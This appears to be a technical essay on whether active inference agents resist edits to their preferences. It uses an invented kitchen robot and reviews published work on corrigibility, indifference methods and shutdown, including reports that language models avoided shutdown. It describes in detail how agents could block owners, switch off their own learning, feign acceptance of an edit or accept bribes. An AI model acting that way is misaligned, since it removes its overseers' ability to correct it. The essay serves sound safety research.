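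As the counts grow, it takes more experience to change them. An agent that has fallen into the hole 50 times has a count of 51 for the hole and 1 for the frisbee, so it would need 50 visits to the frisbee to make the two equal. This is a kind of resistance to correction that involves no planning. In a related test, Sajid, Ball and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning agent similar counts for the location of the reward, and the agent took longer to adapt each time they swapped the frisbee and the hole. When Sajid, Tigas and colleagues discarded preferences older than five episodes, their agents unlearned old preferences and kept exploring.

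They acknowledge that designers who use Pepper give up their only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They would not use it for autonomous vehicles, for example, unless someone supervised the learning of precise preferences.

Changes in C can also affect what an agent knows about the world. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) describes simulated agents that have to manage bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. It reports that agents with a stronger preference for relieving one need visited a narrower range of bodily states, so their beliefs about the other states changed little. The preference wasn't part of the learning rule, but it affected learning by changing the data the agents collected. Likewise, an agent that always returns to the same hole will learn little about the rest of the lake.

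*Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) derives preferences from an expert's demonstrations, so the agent's own habits don't feed back into its goals. Da Costa and colleagues describe agents that have a fixed preference for reward and learn, by counting, which states produce it. Such an agent can be wrong about where the reward is, and if it misjudges its state it adds to the wrong counts, but its goal doesn't change. Torresan and colleagues leave the Dirichlet learning of preferences to future work.

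### Does the agent foresee the change?

The published versions do not predict changes in their own preferences. Sajid, Ball and colleagues score each plan by the agent's current C. C may differ between time steps, but the agent does not predict how the counts will change. Pepper has the same limitation. Its agents plan 15 steps ahead in 50-step episodes and update their counts only when an episode ends, so the update is beyond their planning horizon for most of the episode. Even near the end, their model has no variable for the update. In the terms used for reward functions, both are TI-ignoring agents.

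The equations do not reward learning about C either. Pepper's score has three terms, for preferred outcomes, information about hidden states and information about the network's parameters. Sajid, Ball and colleagues write that learning both A and C adds a contribution to G that makes every location attractive, but their formula for G has only risk and ambiguity terms. They mention elsewhere that one could derive terms for learned parameters.

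A term for C would have a modest effect. Suppose it measured how far one more outcome was expected to shift the Dirichlet distribution. After a single fall, with counts of 2 for the hole and 1 for the frisbee, the term would be 0.265 nats for the frisbee and 0.072 for the hole. It would therefore favor the frisbee by 0.193 nats, much less than the 0.693 nats by which the agent already prefers the hole.

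An agent that did foresee the change could steer it. With a total count of N and a predicted distribution of outcomes Q, the expected preferences after one more outcome are

(N × C + α × Q) / (N + α)

The result equals C only if the agent expects to get exactly what it prefers. In ordinary Bayesian learning, by contrast, an agent's average belief after seeing the evidence must equal its belief beforehand. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn. By that definition, the count rule is riggable whenever the agent has a choice of outcomes. A user's corrections raise a similar problem, since Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function that a user keeps updating can be seen as the output of a learning process. Armstrong's *Motivated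 Value Selection* (2015) is named after an agent's manipulation of the process that selects its values.

If an agent foresees a change in its C, its behavior depends on whether it judges the future by its present C or its future C. The calculations below are new and concern an invented robot.

### Judging by the present C

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned its preferences by counting. Its counts are 3 for tea and 2 for coffee, so C gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each coffee scores 0.405 nats worse than a tea. Its owner offers to take it to her office for a day. The office has only coffee, and the robot would make two cups there, but it would also get a full battery, which is worth 2 nats to it.

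A robot that ignores the trip's effect on its counts will go, because the trip is worth 2 − 0.811 = 1.189 nats. It returns with counts of 3 and 4, and if its precision is high, it makes coffee from then on.

A robot that foresees this and evaluates outcomes with its present C also includes the coffee it would later make at home. Three cups carry a penalty of 1.216 nats, so the robot stays at home if it plans for at least three drinks after the trip. The altered recursion that accounts for future edits gives this result if it computes C′ on each branch by adding the predicted outcomes to the counts.

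This robot would also prefer to stop learning. If it could switch off its counting for the day, it could get the battery and keep its preference for tea, and it would give up as much as 1.189 nats to do so. Realistic agents that learn their utility functions have the same incentive. An agent that can't switch off its learning might limit its later choices instead. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, gives the example of a Go-playing program that makes worse moves to restrict what its future self can do, because that self will evaluate moves in a way the program now considers wrong. The kitchen robot could do this by throwing away the coffee jar before it left.

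The robot has no such objection to learning from its own free choices. At a precision of 1, it makes tea six times in ten, which matches C, so on average its preferences don't move. At a precision of 2, learning from the next drink raises the average chance of tea on the drink after that from 0.692 to 0.708, which the robot prefers. It has reason to avoid only experiences that push its tastes away from their present direction, including any that an owner would arrange to correct it.

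### Judging by the future C

A robot that scores each drink by the C it will have at the time, as the hedonistic agents do, evaluates the change differently. Suppose the robot is back in the kitchen, with the counts still at 3 and 2. It can use a dispenser that gives tea four times in five and coffee otherwise, or a jar that always gives coffee. By its present C, the dispenser scores 0.592 per drink and the jar 0.916. Lower scores are better, so a robot that keeps scoring by its present C uses the dispenser.

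| Drinks planned | Dispenser every time, scored by future C | Jar every time, scored by future C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.592 | 0.916 |
| 6 | 3.37 | 3.40 |
| 7 | 3.91 | 3.72 |

If the robot plans for seven drinks or more, it chooses the jar. Each coffee strengthens its preference for coffee, and in the long run the expected free energy of a coffee from the jar falls to zero. The dispenser's expected free energy never falls below 0.500 nats per drink, because the ambiguity remains even if C matches the dispenser's mixture of tea and coffee. The robot gives up tea, which it likes better at first, because the jar reliably gives coffee. If it had a reliable supply of tea, it would stay with tea, which starts with the higher count.

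This robot can't copy the chess agent's rewrite, which made every outcome worth 1, because coffee's preferred probability can rise only if tea's falls. Only one outcome at a time can have the best possible score, ln 1 = 0, and the agent gets that score only if that outcome occurs. A hedonistic agent with normalised preferences therefore has to choose an outcome and make sure it occurs. The hole-seeking agents and the agents that stared at walls ended up in a similar position, but they didn't foresee the change, which came from feedback between habit and preference.

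Normalisation can also reverse an agent's attitude to learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning on a small grid where an agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the score by 0.1. Asking a parent settles which reward function the agent has, and until then it uses an equal mixture of the two. The agents maximise the reward function they will end up with. In one version, both parents always answer "doctor", and the agent learns to go straight for the money without asking. This scores 4.9 under the mixture but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. In another version, the mother always answers "banker". The agent still asks her, because only hearing the answer changes its reward function. It scores 9.5, compared with the 9.9 it would get by going directly to the money as a banker.

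The first agent refuses to ask because the banker's rewards are ten times larger. With normalised preferences, that difference disappears if each career's C gives 0.9 to its own object and 0.1 to the other's. Whichever answer the agent hears, it can then collect the matching object, which has a surprisal of 0.105 nats. If it doesn't ask, its mixed preferences give each object 0.5, so either one has a surprisal of 0.693. The agent therefore has a reason to ask, and it has no preference between the answers as long as it can reach both objects equally reliably. If the stethoscope were hard to get, the agent would again have a reason to avoid a parent who would answer "doctor".

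## Published claims that active inference agents accept or avoid changes

The kitchen robot resists an edit, ignores it or favours it depending on how it plans. Most published claims about active inference and correction are broader, and they conflict. According to one proposal, such agents would accept correction because they minimise surprise, while a forum comment expresses doubt that they could accept it even in principle. One can test these claims by asking whether the agent represents an edit that it can influence, whose preferences are used to score the future after the edit, and whose preferences the agent expects to act on by then.

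### Preferences in plain English

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes agents whose generative models are written in ordinary language. The observation model A is a set of hypotheses about what the agent should see in each state, the transition model B is a set of causal statements, and the preferences C are a list of instructions, such as to keep solutions simple while passing every test. A large language model uses these texts to do the inference. It ranks the plans once by information gain and preferred outcomes and again by ambiguity and risk, and keeps reasoning until the two rankings agree.

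Many such agents form a hierarchy. Humans set the preferences at the top, and each agent passes preferences down to the agents below it, with a precision that indicates how firm the command is. Agents report errors back up the hierarchy. If the errors persist, a high-level "creator" agent starts new agents with different preferences (C) and different initial beliefs.

Wen claims that this design helps with correction in two ways. People can read and update the agent's preferences through language, and the drive to minimise surprise "promotes corrigibility and responsiveness to corrective feedback". Wen does not derive the second claim or report any experiments. Wen calls the work conceptual and proposes testing it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark of grid puzzles.

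Minimising surprise makes an agent responsive to corrections about facts. If the owner tells the kitchen robot that the blue tin holds coffee, the robot lowers its free energy by revising its beliefs. If she tells it that she would like coffee from now on, it can come to believe that too, but its C still gives tea a probability of 0.9, so it makes tea. An agent can also avoid surprise by acting, as the robot that preferred its present settings display did when it blocked the edit.

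Wen's formula for G scores every plan with the agent's present C, but the framework doesn't specify what an agent should predict about its own later choices. This could matter when an agent plans in language instead of matrices. The fixed-sequence robot's plans named the drink, but a plan such as "let her update my instructions, then carry on" leaves the later actions open. A language model is likely to predict that an assistant with new instructions will follow them. An agent that makes this prediction would be TI-considering, and it would have a reason to resist the update that the matrix version lacked. This is a guess, since nobody has tested such agents, but it suggests the opposite of Wen's claim.

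A readable C makes it easier to see that an edit is needed, and an editable C makes the edit easier to carry out. Neither changes the agent's incentive to prevent the edit, which depends on how strongly C favours tea over coffee. That strength is the same whether C is written as a pair of numbers or as the sentence "serve tea nine times in ten".

Readability might still help a supervisor catch a plan to block an edit. Wen would require agents to state their instrumental goals in words, as extensions of their core preferences. But Wen concedes that interpretability research challenges the assumption that natural language makes language models transparent, and warns that models trained on written principles may learn to give safe-sounding answers that don't reflect what they do.

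If other agents can read an agent's preferences, the gridworld's privacy assumption also no longer holds, and the agent can have new reasons to care about an edit. Wen's agents deal with one another, and an agent that hands out work may favour those with a history of low free energy. An edit could therefore lose an agent work if its colleagues can read its C, or if it would perform worse for a while afterwards. The agent could also gain work if the new preferences suited its colleagues better.

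Wen expects some behaviour that would work against correction, predicting that agents may preserve themselves through conservative updates. One example is an agent that recommends gradual changes to keep its accuracy at detecting shapes. Wen also asks researchers to watch for survival strategies among obsolete agents that face replacement. If an agent scores the future by its present C, a replacement with a different C is as bad as an edit, and the "creator" agent routinely produces such replacements.

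Two of the proposed tests are relevant. One tracks how agents respond to human feedback during a task, and the other, value retention, measures how far they drift from their original constraints under optimisation pressure. An agent that refused every edit would score very well on value retention. To be useful together, the tests would have to distinguish authorised changes from other changes, which the current-RF agents in the gridworld could not do.

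### Adopting someone else's preferences

The owner's request for coffee did not change the robot's behaviour because its C was about drinks. If its C were about her satisfaction, the same request would lead it to make coffee, with no edits needed.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) outlines an agent that learns a model of the world, including other agents and their models of the world. In active inference, a person's model contains their preferences, so an agent that infers the model can act to fulfil them. The paper defines a person's well-being as the log probability of their data under their own model, and harm as the negative of that, so events harm a person when that person's model makes them improbable.

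The agent then chooses actions by a version of G that keeps only one variable from the outside world, the other person's harm:

G = D( P(harm | a, d), P(harm | d) ) + expected ambiguity about the harm

Here *a* stands for the agent's actions, *d* for its data and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The designer chooses the preferred distribution, P(harm | d), to favour low harm, for example by making the probability fall exponentially as harm rises. Da Costa and colleagues use this to sketch Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot from harming people or letting them come to harm. They expect the robot to learn the other two laws from experience. It would learn to obey because disobedience causes harm, and it might learn to protect itself because it can prevent harm only while it exists.

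Under this proposal, the robot treats many corrections as information. When the owner's tastes change, it updates its beliefs about her and leaves C unchanged. It also has a reason to ask her about her tastes, because asking reduces ambiguity. Direct learning, one of the designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper, is a more precise version of this idea.

The owner may still need to edit the robot's own C. She may think it has the wrong idea of harm, or sell it and want it to serve someone else. If it serves several people, she may disagree with how it weighs them against each other. Da Costa and colleagues call this weighing a complex ethical and societal question. They don't say whether the robot's model would include such an edit or whose preferences it would expect to act on afterwards. The formula scores plans by a preferred distribution that may change as data come in, but it doesn't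 specify whether a plan should allow for those changes.

If the robot foresees the edit and its effects, it may refuse. Da Costa and colleagues accept that their agents would do what makes people better off even when those people explicitly order otherwise. Suppose the owner's model gives a probability of 0.05 to the robot refusing an edit, so that a refusal harms her by −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats. Suppose also that the robot expects the edit to make it serve her worse, causing 0.4 nats of harm each morning. With an exponential preference and equally sharp predictions, the robot chooses the option with less total harm. It accepts the edit if it plans for seven mornings (2.8 nats) and refuses if it plans for eight (3.2 nats). It refuses for her sake, but its estimate of harm may be what she wants to correct.

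The planning horizon matters here for the same reason as in the kitchen. Da Costa and colleagues base the robot's horizon on its estimate of how far ahead the person plans, and when there are several people, they expect the robot to adopt the longest horizon among them. A robot that serves a whole household would therefore be more willing to refuse than one that serves only the member who plans least far ahead.

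Harm in this sense also depends on what the person observes. A robot that only pretended to accept the edit would spare its owner the 3 nats until she found out. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a benevolent agent may choose to deceive people, and suggest limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough. They describe their treatment as necessarily conceptual because it needs agents that can represent others with different generative models, and nobody had built those.

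### A cost on changing oneself

Buteau (2026) uses a proof in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* to argue that an active inference agent considering changes to itself will rate large changes poorly by its own G, so an agent that starts out aligned will tend to stay aligned. Buteau's website lists the paper as peer-reviewed and accepted for AGI-26, a conference on artificial general intelligence, but the text there is not the final version.

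Buteau includes the agent's own model (A, B, C and D) in the hidden state. A self-modifying action replaces this model with a successor, while ordinary actions leave it unchanged. The agent's preferences cover only observations, so it has no direct preference for its present settings. It scores the future by its present C and expects the successor's policy to choose later actions. It is a TI-considering agent in the gridworld's terms, and it resembles the kitchen robot with the altered recursion.

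The size of a change is its Fisher–Rao distance. For two distributions *p* and *q* this is

d = 2 arccos( Σ √(p q) )

where the sum runs over the outcomes. The distance is zero for identical distributions and π for distributions that share no outcome. Swapping the kitchen robot's 0.9 and 0.1 is a change of 1.85. For a change with total distance *d*, of which *d*ₐ is the change in A, Buteau's first theorem states

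G(change) − G(no change) ≥ k₁dₐ² + k₂d²

with k₁ and k₂ positive. The first term is ambiguity. An agent that can't afford to simulate its successor exactly remains unsure how the successor would perceive things, and this uncertainty grows with the change in A. A preference edit leaves A alone, so its ambiguity cost is zero and only the risk term, k₂d², remains. That term requires the following:

- The agent evaluates changes to itself with the same G that it uses for everything else.
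- A change of size *d* shifts the agent's policy by at least a fixed multiple of *d*.
- The agent is not "desperate", meaning that its own model already predicts outcomes close to its preferred ones.
- The change does not, on average, make the agent's observations less ambiguous.

In the main text, Buteau argues for the quadratic form of the risk term. The full proof in the appendix assumes only that the change doesn't lower the risk, so a preference edit has a cost of zero or more.

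The kitchen robot example shows how much the second condition matters. The table gives the extra risk of one drink after an edit, under the present C. The figures are new calculations for this invented robot.

| Tea's probability after the edit | Distance from 0.9 | Extra risk, precision 1 | Extra risk, precision 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.071 | 0.000 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
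| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.311 | −0.008 |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.758 | 2.197 |

At a precision of 1, the robot makes tea and coffee in the proportions that C specifies, so every change in C changes its behaviour. The extra risk is then between about a third and three fifths of the squared distance, as the theorem predicts. At a precision of 16, the robot keeps making tea after the first three edits, so the extra risk is zero or slightly negative. After the third edit, it makes coffee about once in 660 drinks, which is a little closer to the one in ten that it prefers. Buteau says the second condition holds generically, but a precise agent with few options can violate it over most of the range.

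The row for 0.99 also differs from the earlier result, in which a robot with a precision of 1 favoured an edit that sharpened its preferences. Buteau's risk term compares the whole mixture of drinks with C, so too little coffee counts against the edit. The altered recursion scores each drink separately and then averages the scores, so every coffee counts as a loss.

Buteau tested the argument on small random models. Changing C by a distance of 0.6, equivalent to lowering the robot's probability for tea from 0.9 to about 0.66, added about 0.007 nats of risk when the agent's model was accurate. This was roughly ten times the effect of an equally large change to any other component. But at the simulated agents' precision of 16, 0.007 nats makes keeping the old preferences only about 1.1 times as likely as changing them. The agents looked two steps ahead, and a longer horizon would increase the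 added risk. The simulations measured the predicted risk but did not let the agents choose, so Buteau leaves open whether an agent would turn down a change that added much more risk.

### Whether the same cost applies to outside edits

Buteau restricts the theorem to self-modification and states that external changes need separate mechanisms. The penalty discourages change in every direction, including towards better alignment, so correction of a misaligned agent must "come from outside its own objective". This assumes that the agent will not block outside correction.

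In Buteau's model, only the agent's own self-modifying actions change its settings, so it cannot foresee an owner's edit or close the door to prevent one. But the model could represent this with a small extension, in which the owner makes her edit if the door is open. The same risk term then applies in the branch where she gets in, because it compares the successor's outcomes with the present C regardless of who made the successor. For the swap at a precision of 1, the extra risk of 1.758 nats equals the incentive in the altered recursion when the later self samples its drink. The risk term that keeps an aligned agent from drifting would therefore give a misaligned one a reason to keep its owner out.

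Buteau also argues that the cost becomes more effective as agents become more capable, because an agent that knows itself well enough to plan a modification can also tell what it would cost. The same self-knowledge would help it foresee the effects of someone else's edit.

A penalty that grows with the square of the change is small for small changes, so the owner can get past the robot's resistance by changing its preferences in steps. Suppose the robot has a precision of 16, looks one drink ahead, and incurs a penalty of 0.5 nats for blocking. Swapping its preferences in one edit adds 2.197 nats of risk, so it blocks. If she instead lowers tea's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, then to 0.4, then to 0.1, the robot judges each edit by the C it has at the time, and the extra risks are −0.008, 0.404 and 0.011. Each is below 0.5, so the robot does better by letting her in every time. Someone who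 wanted to corrupt the robot could use the same method.

The method fails if the robot foresees the whole series, because it then judges the final result by its first C. Buteau's second theorem about series of modifications evaluates them all from the first agent's point of view, but it covers only changes in perception. The step from 0.6 to 0.4 is also a problem for Buteau's corollary about alignment, because this small change in C reverses what the robot does. Buteau argues that changes near such a reversal incur a high ambiguity penalty, but according to the paper, ambiguity depends only on A, which this edit doesn't change.

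The exception for desperate agents applies to an edit when the edit wouldn't change what the robot does. If there is no tea in the house and the robot doesn't expect any, it will make coffee under either set of preferences. Both futures score 2.303 under its present C, so the robot lets its owner in. She could therefore get her edit accepted by throwing away the tea first. Otherwise the exception doesn't help her, because a robot that reliably serves tea to someone who wants coffee is doing well by its own C. Buteau notes that the environment can show an agent that its beliefs are wrong but contains no preferences to compare C with.

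Some edits would also change the robot's perception, for example if the owner replaced its drink sensor. Buteau's ambiguity term would then apply whether or not the agent was desperate, but there is a problem with how the paper calculates it. Suppose there is an even chance that someone has wired the new sensor backwards, so that it is right one time in ten instead of nine. The robot can't predict how the sensor will read a cup of tea, and the entropy of that reading is 0.693 nats. If the robot knew the wiring, the entropy would be 0.325. Buteau counts the full 0.693 as ambiguity. But the paper also makes the agent's own model part of the hidden state, and ambiguity in the standard G is the uncertainty that remains when the hidden state is known, which is 0.325. The other 0.368 nats are information the robot would gain about its new sensor, which the standard G rewards. On that reading, uncertainty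 about a successor is no reason to avoid it. This objection is an inference from the formulas and does not affect the risk term.

### A belief about what kind of agent one is

Leventov, an independent researcher who writes about active inference, doubts in a forum comment that such agents are "corrigible even in principle". An agent could discover the free energy principle, or read about it, and come to believe that it is an active inference agent. It might then disregard whatever people tried to impose on it, because this would contradict that belief. In his post *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, he writes that an agent may in some situations prefer its prior that it minimises free energy to any "alignment" priors its designers gave it. Wen's agents could already know the principle, since a language model can learn it from its training text.

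An edit to C doesn't contradict an agent's belief that it minimises expected free energy. A robot that prefers coffee does this just as a robot that prefers tea does, so the belief gives the robot no reason to favour either set of preferences. A more drastic change, such as replacing the planner with a program that only carries out orders, would contradict the belief. Leventov himself is unsure whether the statement that an agent minimises free energy has any non-trivial content.

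Even then, contradicting a belief is different from frustrating a preference. In the formula for G, only C determines which outcomes are bad. A robot that believes it will go on preferring tea, and learns that its owner plans otherwise, can update the belief. Leventov's argument works only if the belief acts as a preference, and active inference does sometimes treat beliefs as preferences. Da Costa and colleagues write that "expectations are preferences" in this framework, whereas Champion and colleagues keep the agent's target distribution separate from its model of the world. Under that separation, what the agent reads about itself changes its predictions but not its C.

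An agent that learns its preferences by counting observations could come to prefer its current settings because it sees them often. Suppose the kitchen robot sees its settings display once a day and adds each reading to its counts, which start at one each for "tea" and "coffee". After one day of "tea" the counts are 2 and 1. An edit would change the display to "coffee", which scores ln 2 = 0.693 nats worse than "tea", more than the 0.5-nat penalty for blocking the edit. After eight days the counts are 9 and 1, and the robot blocks the edit 85 per cent of the time at a precision of 1. This happens even if the robot compares fixed sequences and does not predict that an edit would change its drinks. The result is close to what Leventov fears, and a designer could prevent it by leaving the display out of C.

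## Ways to remove the incentive to block an edit

Leaving the settings display out of C removes one reason to block an edit, but a kitchen robot that predicts its own later choices has another. It expects to make coffee after the swap, which its current C scores 2.197 nats worse per planned drink. TI-ignoring planning would remove this reason by keeping the robot from foreseeing the edit. Four other designs let the robot foresee the edit but change how it scores its options.

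Researchers developed these designs for agents that maximise a reward or utility. The scores below are new calculations that apply the designs to the kitchen robot. As before, C gives tea 0.9 and coffee 0.1, and the owner is about to swap these numbers. Blocking her adds 0.5 nats to the score, and the edited robot always takes its best option. If no remedy is applied and the robot has one drink to make, allowing the edit scores 2.303 and blocking it scores 0.605.

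### Compensating the robot for its loss

A designer can cancel the loss by having the robot subtract it from G. On every branch where the edit happens, the robot calculates how much worse the future becomes, judged by its present C, and deducts that amount. For one drink the deduction is 2.303 − 0.105 = 2.197, so allowing the edit scores 0.105. The robot then blocks with probability 0.38 at a precision of 1 and 0.018 at a precision of 8. The robot that compares fixed sequences blocks with the same probabilities, but this robot knows that it will be making coffee.

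Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe methods that aim to leave an agent with no reason to make an event more or less likely. If a method does this by compensating the agent, the amount has to be exact, as Holtman (2020) shows with a simulated car factory in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. The agent can build ten cars in each of 25 time steps. It earns 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car, until people press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. They will press it after step 6, but the agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, the agent lobbies for a delay, and with enough influence it puts off the press for the whole run. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 1.5, the agent still lobbied for a delay. At 2 it stopped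 lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

A fixed deduction would go wrong in the kitchen in the same way. A robot that plans ten drinks expects to lose 21.97 nats, so a deduction of 2.197 would hardly affect it. A deduction of 21.97 would make a robot that plans one drink give up almost 20 nats to bring the edit about. Holtman's agent therefore calculates the term itself when people press the button, as the value of the future without a press minus the value of the future after one. Holtman credits this idea to Armstrong. With this term, the agent built petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards, at every level of influence in the comparison. Holtman also proves that the method works in a broad range of worlds. The proof assumes that the agent can keep its reward function intact and that nothing else in the world reacts to which function it has (the gridworld's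 privacy assumption).

The factory agent has both goals from the start, and the button only switches between them. It values each future by the goal that will apply in that future. If the kitchen robot did the same, the term for the swap would be zero, because coffee scores as well under the new C as tea does under the old one. If it compares both futures under the present C, the term is 2.197. That comparison also doesn't require the designer to write down the new preferences in advance.

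An uncertain edit has epistemic value for the robot if its display will show whether the owner went ahead. The deduction cancels the expected loss on the drink but not this epistemic value, which is greatest when the chance of an edit is one half. If the owner has made up her mind, the robot therefore gains by talking to her until she is unsure. To remove this incentive, the designer of an active inference agent would have to cancel the epistemic value as well.

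A compensated robot also has no reason to prepare for the edit. If coffee costs anything to buy, the robot will buy only tea before the edit. Holtman's agent made a similar mistake when it upgraded its petrol line in the last step before the press and never used the upgrade. It also did not give up one car to stop a process that would later disable its electric production, and after the breakdown it built nothing. Holtman fixed this by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent would be unable to earn a minimum amount under the new goal. The equivalent for the robot is a strong preference for keeping some coffee in the house. *Human Control* (2023) adds that indifference gives an agent no incentive to keep people properly informed, so the robot has no reason to tell its owner if she is about to type the wrong numbers.

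The deduction doesn't remove every incentive to block an edit. Holtman's agent pressed or disabled its own button if doing so raised car production by 1 per cent, and it was indifferent if production stayed the same. In the kitchen example, the 0.5-nat penalty for blocking stops smaller gains from having this effect. Someone could also bribe the robot to delete the deduction from its code. Without the deduction, the robot would block the owner. By its present score, that outcome is 0.605 instead of 0.105, which is 0.5 nats worse, so any bribe worth more than that would be enough. Holtman's factory agent gave up its equivalent term for six petrol cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it held out until the bribe reached 5,006. Holtman warns that too high a penalty would make an agent put a lot of resources into guarding against remote dangers, such as meteorites,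 and would expose it to blackmail.

The deduction must also cover everything that comes with the edit. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version in which an agent that is shut down receives the reward it expected once it had reached the shutdown button. The agent could still have a reason to avoid the button. Suppose the owner has to unplug the kitchen robot to edit it, and the robot calculates its deduction only after she pulls the plug. The deduction then covers the coffee but not the flat battery, so the robot still has a reason to block her. The paper suggests using the reward that the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, which would cover both.

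Nobody appears to have published a test of a compensating term in an active inference agent. Holtman's simulated agent has a perfect model of its world and does not learn.

### Adding a preference for accepting edits

A designer could instead make C cover how the robot treats its owner, with odds of *k* to 1 in favour of letting her make the edit over keeping her out. This improves the score for allowing by ln *k*, relative to blocking. Over T later drinks the edit adds T ln 9 to the score, while blocking adds 0.5 once. The robot therefore does better by allowing the edit only if

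ln k > T ln 9 − 0.5, which means k > 9^T × e^(−0.5)

| Later drinks | Odds at which the robot is evenly split | Odds at which it blocks once in 100 times, precision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 540 |
| 2 | 49 | 4,900 |
| 5 | 36,000 | 3.5 million |
| 10 | 2.1 billion | 210 billion |

The odds rise so fast because the robot satisfies the new preference once but makes the wrong drink every time. A designer can avoid this by attaching the preference to every drink, so that with each one C also gives odds of *k* to 1 to the owner's latest request being in force. The robot then allows the edit if *k* exceeds 9 × e^(−0.5/T), which is 5.5 for one drink, 8.6 for ten, and never more than 9. The owner must include the same preference in every C she installs, or the robot may block later edits.

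Preferences about requests also matter to the theory of whether agents will resist shutdown. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proved in 2024 that an agent which can influence its own off switch will reliably prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects from staying on. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, and not about whether it has interfered with the switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out preferences that depend on a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent that cares about human wishes could prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down. Such an agent isn't indifferent between defying a request and obeying it, so Thornley's theorem does not apply to it. Thorstad also disputes a second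 theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, because it assumes that an agent's training is no evidence of what it will do in situations it has not met.

The kitchen robot with the added preference is the kind of agent Thorstad describes. He shows that such a preference can change whether an agent resists, but not how strong the preference has to be. If the robot counts obedience only once and plans ten drinks, a preference of a million to one is too weak. Thorstad thinks it is a large assumption that agents would care so little about human wishes that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Judging by the table, an agent with a long horizon could care a good deal about those wishes and still refuse an edit.

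Some evidence on strength comes from language models. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. These models do not compute G, and they may have been unsure which instruction took priority, so the comparison with the robot is loose.

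A preference that applies only after a request can give the robot a reason to avoid the request. Suppose C gives refusing a request a near-zero probability and gives "nobody asked" the same probability as "she asked and I agreed". If the owner asks, the robot complies and scores 2.303, where lower is better. If she never asks, it scores 0.105. It would therefore accept a penalty of up to 2.197 nats per drink to avoid hearing the request, for instance by disconnecting the doorbell. The designer could raise the preference for having agreed until it makes up for the lost coffee, but this is the compensating term again, and it has to be just as exact. If it is too strong, the robot will try to get edited. With one drink to make and odds of 540 to 1 for an accepted edit over everything else, an edit leaves the robot 4.1 nats better off than no edit, so it has good reason to ring the owner and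 suggest one.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trained agents that illustrate both errors. In one gridworld, an agent had to cross a tile that usually sent it a shutdown signal, but could first press a button to disable the tile. Agents that could not refuse the signal learned to press the button in 63 per cent of runs in one layout and 80 per cent in another. In a second gridworld, picking certain fruit led a supervisor to send the agent new goals. Agents that could not refuse the new goals hardly ever picked that fruit, while agents with a large reward for accepting them often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for the fruit that led to new goals.

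Rewarding acceptance did not always produce it either. In the shutdown grid, agents that had started with practice at refusing accepted shutdown in only 9 per cent of runs, even though the reward for shutting down was 128, four times the reward for reaching the goal. None of these were active inference agents, and there seems to be no published test of adding a preference for edits to one.

### Scoring every action as though the robot will refuse the edit

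Hudson proposes giving the agent a way to refuse updates without penalty, then training it to accept them. The method can start from any goal that does not concern the agent's own settings.

1. Replace the agent's long-term goal with an immediate one. The reward for an action becomes the total that the original goal predicts from taking it, and the agent looks no further than this one reward. This doesn't yet change its behaviour, because blocking an update still has a higher predicted total than allowing it.
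2. Split each action into two versions, one that refuses any update that arrives and one that accepts it. Refusing must cost nothing. The agent then has no reason to spend anything on preventing updates.
3. Reward both versions with the total that the original goal predicts if the agent refuses. Accepting now costs the agent nothing.
4. Add a small bonus for the version that accepts.

A bonus lowers the kitchen robot's score, and lower scores are better. With a bonus of 1 nat, the four options are as follows.

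| Option | G under present C | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open, refuse the edit | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Leave the door open, accept the edit | 2.303 | −0.895 |
| Block the door, refuse the edit | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Block the door, accept the edit | 0.605 | −0.395 |

The best option is now to leave the door open and accept the edit. The edit goes through 98 per cent of the time at a precision of 8 and 46 per cent at a precision of 1. A larger bonus makes acceptance more reliable, but at a precision of 1 the robot will still block the door 38 per cent of the time, because the bonus is the same whether the door is open or shut.

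The bonus doesn't have to grow with the number of drinks, unlike the odds in the previous design. Both versions of an action get the score for refusing, so the coffee doesn't affect the comparison between them. A large bonus doesn't lead the robot to seek edits either, because the robot gets it for choosing to accept, whether or not the owner turns up.

The scores for refusing match those in the published recursion of sophisticated inference, but Hudson's robot isn't mistaken about its own next action. It correctly predicts what would happen if it refused, and accepts anyway. A refused edit also leaves the settings display unchanged, so unlike the compensated robot, Hudson's robot could not gain information from the display by keeping the owner undecided.

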